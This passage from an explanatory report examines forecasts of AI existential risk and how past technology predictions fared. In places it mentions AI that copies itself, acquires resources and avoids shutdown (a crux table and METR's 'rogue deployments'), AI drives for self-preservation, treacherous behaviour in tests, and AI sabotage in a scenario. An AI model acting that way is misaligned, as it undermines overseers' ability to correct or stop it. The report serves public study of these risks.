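| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030. Taken together, the results probably favor the experts' picture of AI progress by roughly the ratio for a single question, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but the tests are not independent, since much the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

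Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, with experts further off.

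The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term dangers. Superforecasters' general record therefore gives little support to their low estimate for AI. One badly wrong forecast about a mathematics contest doesn't refute that estimate, but it does count against anyone whose low estimate depended mainly on AI progressing slowly.

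People who worry about AI can also forecast its abilities well. Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is some evidence that they judge capabilities well, but it doesn't test their judgment of danger.

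### Eight weeks of argument

The institute answered its critics with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject and knew it well. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

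Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's view, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Skeptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this modest convergence, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had begun to give AI after GPT-4's release.

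Both sides could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap between their forecasts. The definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, doesn't explain it either. When asked instead how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity, the concerned group said 32% and the skeptics said 1%.

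Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it occurred. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant should consider a catastrophe if the event did not occur. The table gives selected medians, with the concerned group's first in each pair.

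| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32.4%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
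| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
| Lethal technologies make great progress | 40%, 20% | 25%, 0.75% | 25%, 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.1% | 25%, 0.1% |

Of the near-term questions, the one about METR did the most to narrow the disagreement. Knowing its answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Knowing the answer about economic growth, which Christiano used to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones, would not be expected to change the typical member's estimate of the danger in either group.

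Skeptics couldn't expect to change their minds much, partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Yet a finding by METR would have raised their estimate tenfold. The small rogue deployments that METR now considers plausible fall short of the event in the table but are arguably partway there, with more than three years to go.

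The two groups were much closer in their long-term forecasts. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. Over the next thousand years, skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. But they expected AI to advance at very different speeds. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

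Most of the skeptics were therefore closer to the gradualists than to Huang. One skeptic called a 1% risk high. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. No event by 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better, which may be why the cruxes explained so little of the disagreement.

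### Whether doubters know the arguments

AI researchers who doubt the danger might do so simply because they have never studied it. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by emailing 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

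Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the concerned camp's argument that power helps with almost any aim. About 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Respondents who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

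Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism, but the evidence is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with disagreeing that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding the idea, since 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, including many who did not know the term.

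Field also had participants read one of four short texts, some of them warnings about advanced AI, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing, and their opinions barely changed either. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some researchers give the danger little thought, but not why others know the arguments and still reject them.

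Field's respondents also differed on whether existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans, and this difference may matter more. On a five-point scale of agreement that they can, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, so many in the last two groups shared Yann LeCun's doubts. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, England, so their answers may not be typical. But someone who doubts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence can understand instrumental convergence and still not worry about current companies.

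### Whether it is a Bay Area belief

The leading American laboratories and many of the people who worry about them are in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these surveys reports results for the Bay Area or for laboratory staff, so they can't show directly whether the fear is concentrated there. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which offers the closest evidence, the median estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. It was also 5% among people who took their first degree in North America or Europe, but 10% among those who took it in Asia.

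That is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderate concern is peculiar to California. But "industry" covers far more than the leading laboratories, and people often move after they graduate, so the averages could easily hide a small group with much higher estimates.

Public statements suggest that such a group exists. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% and 70%, based on different assumptions, from researchers who work or have worked at leading laboratories. But researchers who volunteer estimates to the press may be more worried than their colleagues.

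Belief in imminent superintelligence seems to depend more on people's community than on where they live. Williams finds it among people who work on AI and AI safety, and among effective altruists and rationalists, the movement around LessWrong. These communities have members far from California, including Field's respondents in England. Some people near San Francisco don't share the belief, including Huang and Marc Andreessen, who both run companies there.

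Survey results can depend strongly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of people who had come to hear about the danger. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. AI had advanced in the meantime and the wording differed slightly, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event. A laboratory whose founders talk about superintelligence may attract staff in the same way.

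### Inside knowledge and social influence

Laboratory staff know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's private account of how much AI was speeding up its research went further than its public one, and METR's estimate in November surprised several outside specialists. This is a good reason to listen to them about how fast AI is improving.

Access to unreleased models is a weaker reason to defer to AI company staff about extinction than about the models themselves, because staff still have to guess how future, more capable models would behave. Evan Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his fear of extinction must rest largely on argument rather than on anything a model has done.

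Selection is just as hard to measure. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Even if thinking about it caused the whole difference, it would add only four percentage points, leaving most of the gap to MIRI's 90% unexplained.

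The 2023 study found more direct evidence that people look to their peers. The near-term question skeptics found most informative was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust, since a respected colleague's change of mind suggests that important new evidence has appeared. That is a sensible way to learn, but it means that opinions within a group are not independent. Agreement among a hundred researchers who rely partly on one another is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who reached their views separately.

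*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 models to the question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among people. But the models learned from much the same writing, so their agreement adds very little to what people had already said. For the same reason, though to a lesser degree, agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from safety researchers who read the same forum or superforecasters who compare notes.

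A laboratory could help separate these explanations by asking recruits for their estimates anonymously before they start work and again a year later. If recruits were already worried when they arrived, that would point to selection. If estimates rose only among those with access to unreleased models, inside knowledge would be the better explanation. If recruits' estimates moved toward their team's average, social influence would be the better explanation.

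## How earlier predictions about AI have turned out

AI researchers began predicting human-level machines in the 1950s, and the best-known deadlines passed without them. Jensen Huang sees such failures as a reason to distrust today's warnings. Many predictions about what AI could not do have also failed, often within a year or two, and a few people forecast the past five years rather well.

### Decades too early

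Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That year I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

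The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, lists many failed predictions, some by people who warn about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In 1993, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

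The catalogue shows that leading experts can be confident and wrong by decades. It can't show how often AI forecasters are wrong, because it contains only forecasts that failed or are still open. Missed deadlines are also weak evidence of how far off human-level AI is, since every forecast of a date before 2030 will have failed whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

A forecast over a short period can be wrong by a large factor and still miss by only a few years. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, about four times as long. The AI Futures Project said in November 2026 that it expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that also took four times as long as predicted, the researcher would arrive by about the start of 2031, which would still leave institutions very little time.

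This correction assumes that today's forecasters have the right approach and have only misjudged how long it will take. Simon and Minsky relied largely on programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and that approach stalled. Yann LeCun thinks language models will stall in the same way. If he is right, multiplying the forecast by four would still give too early a date.

### Scans and radiologists

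In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

The advice to stop training radiologists was bad. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States has grown, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, and there are still too few of them.

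Hinton's 2016 claim about AI's ability has held up better, though five years was too short. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. This method required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than the standard one. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI alone would do better, and breast screening is only a small part of what radiologists do. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

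This forecast was mostly wrong about hospitals, though Huang counts it as a failed forecast about AI. Its failure supports the gradualists' view that a job can survive after machines learn to do its best-known task. It is much weaker evidence that AI will be slow to gain such abilities.

### Limits that did not hold

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 four months after that. Williams cites such confident predictions as an example of what a responsible skeptic should avoid.

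Predictions about particular tasks are easier to check.

| Who doubted it, and when | Task | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | By March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| A reader who bet against Scott Alexander, June 2022 | Draw several objects in the exact arrangement a prompt describes, by June 2025 | 2025 (GPT-4o) |
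| Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, March 2023 | Understand that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means others can't reason with John | The same month (ChatGPT) |

LeCun had said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn his example, because the information was not in any text. A later model could have learned the answer from people discussing his remark, but current models also solve new versions of the problem. Chomsky and his co-authors were more cautious and wrote only that a model might well get the sentence wrong. Alexander declared victory too early, three months into the bet, and had to withdraw the claim, but he won shortly before the deadline.

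Some of the critics' forecasts are still open. In May 2022 Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to convert any ordinary mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. That forecast now looks doubtful, because AI has since produced a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, although Marcus specified arbitrary proofs rather than a single famous one. He also listed cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which depends on robots as well as language models.

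Doubters have also misjudged the industry's business prospects. Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent industry critic, said of Meta, "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion.

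Even people worried about AI have underestimated how fast it would progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Bio Anchors*, put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Scott Alexander, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, points out that the report assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at the assumed rate and about two at the real one.

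### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, is a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and continued in the same way through 2026. He said he fully expected events to diverge quickly from the story.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them.

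| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluator spent about an hour grading Kokotajlo's predictions, mostly by intuition, so the totals are rough. The total row also gives 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which doesn't match the yearly figures. For comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that predicts the next twelve months, scores 33 of its 69 past forecasts as hits, or 48%. Kokotajlo got 54% fully right while predicting up to three years ahead. Different people graded the two sets, and nobody made sure the questions were equally hard.

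His best predictions were about the technology. For 2025 he wrote that "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore" and that researchers would instead run them for longer before they answered, in what he called bureaucracies. Companies did start training models to reason at length, and agents that call on other agents look much like his bureaucracies. For 2026 he wrote that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". He also expected researchers to invent situations in which AIs behaved treacherously, with results so erratic that people could use them to support almost any conclusion.

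Kokotajlo's predictions about society and the physical world were less accurate. In his story, AI propaganda splits the internet by 2026 into territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, and Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" set of services that includes its own email and payments. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this", though he thinks some of the influence could be real and hard to see. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

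Some of his predictions were too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already competing with people in 2022, although its opponents did not know it was a machine. He predicted that the chip battle between the United States and China would come in 2024, two years after it did. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He now thinks this was partly because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay to play Minecraft with a chatbot.

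Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote his 2021 essay. People remember the essay largely because it was right, which creates a selection effect, since some scenarios will look good by chance if enough people write them. But luck is a poor explanation for getting both the order of several technical changes and most of the dates right. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that did better.

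### AI 2027 so far

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
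| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The error in the first row is larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when AI 2027 came out. Models gained 2.5 points, while AI 2027 had predicted a gain of 13. AI also helped with AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario overestimated how much it was helping at the start. AI 2027 was more accurate about agents, which it expected to be impressive but unreliable, and more useful for programming than for everyday tasks such as ordering food.

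The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error. They deserve credit for publishing both figures, but readers in 2025 saw the graph with the error.

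At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. That made the scenario look about a year too early, but AI progress then sped up. In April, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timelines, had expected slower progress. The others' forecasts had moved toward its date of 2032 before becoming earlier again, so any assessment of the scenario made now could look wrong in six months.

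Other forecasts of fast progress have mixed records. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) judged three of his eight main predictions on track, four undecided, and one clearly wrong, which was that open models would fade. A forecaster quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* expected AI to score 75% that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model got 37.2%. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, who had expected human-level AI by now, had also been too optimistic.

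### Deutsche Bank's argument from bad predictions

Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank made a more general version of Huang's argument in a September 2026 report. He reviewed bad predictions about technology and concluded that people should be cautious about forecasts of AI doom. But his examples include people who underestimated a technology as well as people who overestimated it, and the underestimates aren't a reason to be calm about AI.

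Errors in both directions are a reason to be less certain, but not necessarily less worried. Someone in 2026 might think superintelligence is ten years away, give or take two. If Cox's examples persuade them to widen that margin to eight years, they have to plan for it arriving as early as 2028 or as late as 2044. A collection of famous mistakes also leaves out the forecasts that came true, so it can't show how much wider the range should be.

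Deutsche Bank itself takes early dates seriously. 张 (2026), in *生存还是毁灭？*, describes a later report from the bank on what superintelligence around 2030 would mean for investors. The bank expects every industry to divide into companies that adopt the technology and companies that fail, which it calls a matter of relative value, not doomsday. This judgment about share prices has no bearing on whether anyone could control the systems those companies would adopt.

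### From speed to extinction

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make people trust *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The 2021 essay covered the steps from models that predict text to agents that do work. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but more steps, including an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo agrees that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

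His record is good evidence about the speed of AI progress, but the scores for 2022 to 2025 don't show how dangerous a fast takeoff would be. Suppose his record persuades two people to raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 60%. If one of them thinks a fast takeoff would have a 10% chance of ending in extinction, their estimate of the risk from that source rises from 2% to 6%. If the other puts that chance at 1%, their estimate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. They agree about how fast AI is moving but still disagree by a factor of ten about the danger.

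Kokotajlo's predictions were weakest on how governments, companies and the public would respond to AI. The risk of extinction depends partly on that response, which would decide whether anyone stopped a dangerous system in time. LeCun, who doubts the threat, was wrong about what a model could learn from text. That error is a reason to discount his views on the limits of language models, but it does little to refute his claim that designers could build safe machines of another kind.

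The predictions most relevant to the danger are about what AI systems would try to do. Kokotajlo expected that in 2024 they would pursue unintended goals only in obvious ways that people would quickly correct, and he was roughly right about the models of that time. His predictions about stronger models have not yet been tested, since *AI 2027* places the sabotage in September 2027.

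## What became of earlier predicted technological catastrophes

Steven Pinker and other doubters also cite other technologies that people expected to bring disaster but that proved harmless. But a predicted disaster can fail to arrive because the danger never existed, because people acted in time, or because it has not happened yet. People also ignored some warnings that turned out to be right.

| Feared catastrophe | Warning | Response | Outcome |
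|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | 1942 | Physicists calculated whether it could | Mechanism wrong |
| A particle collider destroys the Earth | 2008 | Physicists studied cosmic rays and dense stars | Mechanism wrong |
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | 1968 | Farmers planted better crops | Wrong, as harvests outgrew population |
| Bacteria with spliced genes spread disease | 1974 | Scientists paused, then worked under safeguards | Mechanism mostly wrong |
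| Computers fail on January 1, 2000 | 1990s | Organizations spent at least $200 billion | Real in some large systems, which people repaired; wrong about a general collapse |
| CFC gases destroy the ozone layer | 1974 | Governments phased them out | Real, and action averted most of the harm |
| Asbestos dust kills workers | 1898 | Weak rules for decades | Real, and largely ignored |
| Leaded gasoline poisons the public | 1925 | Very little for about 50 years | Real, and ignored |
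| Nuclear war | From 1945 | Treaties, hotlines, smaller arsenals | Unresolved |
| Population and industry collapse by 2072 | 1972 | No coordinated response | Unresolved |
| Self-copying machines consume living things | 1986 | A scientific inquiry | Unresolved, as nobody has built one |

### Two fears that physicists calculated away

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If so, the heat from fusion would fuse more nitrogen, and the first test could start a fire that spread around the world.

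Hans Bethe soon concluded that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and Teller and two colleagues later wrote out the full calculation. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss, and even under assumptions that favored ignition, the loss was always greater. The first bomb exploded on July 16, 1945, without igniting the atmosphere.

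The written report is dated 1946, a year after the test. It ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments. The calculation that dispelled Teller's fear was right, but physicists at the same laboratory later got a different one badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because a form of lithium they had thought nearly inert took part in the reaction, and the fallout sickened people on nearby islands.

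The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, prompted a similar fear. Before it started up in September 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it. They argued that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. The court dismissed the case.

Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. They estimated that cosmic rays had already caused as many such collisions on Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programs would. This argument did not fully settle the question of black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to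 stay. Physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even a fast black hole. Very old ones still exist, so such black holes either never form or do no harm. The collider has been running at high energy since 2010.

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues objected that a safety argument can be mistaken. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw, most of the remaining risk comes from the possible flaw, which the one-in-a-billion figure barely reflects. The astronomical evidence helps because it relies less on theories about how black holes behave and more on what has already happened.

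### Famine and the limits to growth

The biologist Paul Ehrlich declared at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries in that decade, but they killed a few million people. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the average person has more to eat.

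Harvests grew mainly because farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertilizer and irrigation. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if these changes averted a disaster, because he had said that no crash program could prevent it. Ehrlich's book didn't prompt the solution either, since India had imported 18,000 tons of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico in 1966, two years before its publication.

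Fear of population growth, which Ehrlich was not alone in spreading, also did harm by helping governments justify coercion. India sterilized about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force.

In 1972 Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome. They used a computer model, World3, to simulate how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall suddenly.

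The forecast of collapse in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) runs until 2072, but critics often treat it as a failure already because of a table showing how long various minerals would last if consumption kept growing. Known reserves of gold would run out in nine years, and five times as much gold would last 29 years. Both dates have passed, and mines still produce gold. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with real data. Two fitted best, one that ends in collapse and one in which technology limits the damage to a moderate decline. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so the good fit does little to show which lies ahead.

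Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces today's AI forecasts directly back to these books. In *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), he argues that World3 made Ehrlich's rough calculations look scientifically rigorous, and that charts and simulations now do the same for fears about AI. His criticism fits forecasts that extend a trend without accounting for what might change it, but it fits World3 less well, because that model was built to study what would change the trends.

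### Things that copy themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria of a type that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked laboratories around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They said that nobody yet knew how large the danger was, and they did not predict a disaster by any date.

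About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that depended on the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The US government issued similar rules in 1976.

No known outbreak of disease has resulted from recombinant DNA research, though the safeguards might have prevented one. Better evidence that the fear was mistaken came from researchers who put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and by 1982 bacteria carrying a human gene were producing insulin for sale.

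The wider worry about engineered diseases has outlasted the one about Berg's experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers who had been trying to make a contraceptive for pests reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had enabled it to kill even some vaccinated mice.

Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, warned about self-copying machines in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce about 69 billion machines. In less than two days, the machines would weigh more than the Earth. This scenario, which people called "grey goo", had no predicted date.

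Boran (2026) recounts in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that by 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term "grey goo", and Britain's Royal Society had examined the danger and judged it too remote for regulators to worry about. Boran sees this as part of a pattern in which people check the mathematics less when the name is scarier.

Drexler's mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the self-copying machines never run short of energy or materials. The descendants of a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth within two days if they had unlimited food, but real bacteria soon run out. Machines would face limits too, which makes the two-day timetable doubtful, though a self-copying machine might still do serious damage. Nobody has come close to building one, so the question remains open.

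### Nuclear war

In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued unchecked and spread to other countries, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Three years later President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Governments acted on the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and that year they joined Britain in banning most nuclear tests. Most countries later signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

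Luck may also have helped prevent nuclear war. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

The absence of nuclear war makes some estimates of the danger implausible. If the chance of war had been 5% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been only about 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%. Snow's ten years passed without an explosion, but the world could still have been in considerable danger then, and it may be now.

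### The year 2000 bug

To save space, early programmers wrote years with two digits. A computer that stored the year 2000 as "00" might read it as 1900, and subtracting a birth year of 65 from 00 would give an age of minus 65. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions a woman of 104 who was invited to a class for four-year-olds in 1992 because she was born in "88".

Expectations for January 1, 2000 varied widely. The religious writer Gary North thought the Y2K bug would destroy modern society, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%. American officials worried less about their own country than about others. President Bill Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, and the U.S. Department of Commerce did not expect total output to suffer for long. In September 1999, a Senate committee warned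 of possible breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K effort, estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem and the rest of the world another $100 billion (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). That is about $360 per American and $17 per person elsewhere. Other estimates of the world total reach $500 billion or more. The change to 2000 then passed quietly almost everywhere.

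| Country | Preparation | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion, beginning in 1995 | Late Medicare payments, some double billing on credit cards, a partly disabled spy satellite |
| Australia | About A$12 billion | At first, nothing worse than a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date |
| Italy | Official coordinating body first met in February 1999; repairs only to critical systems | Few |
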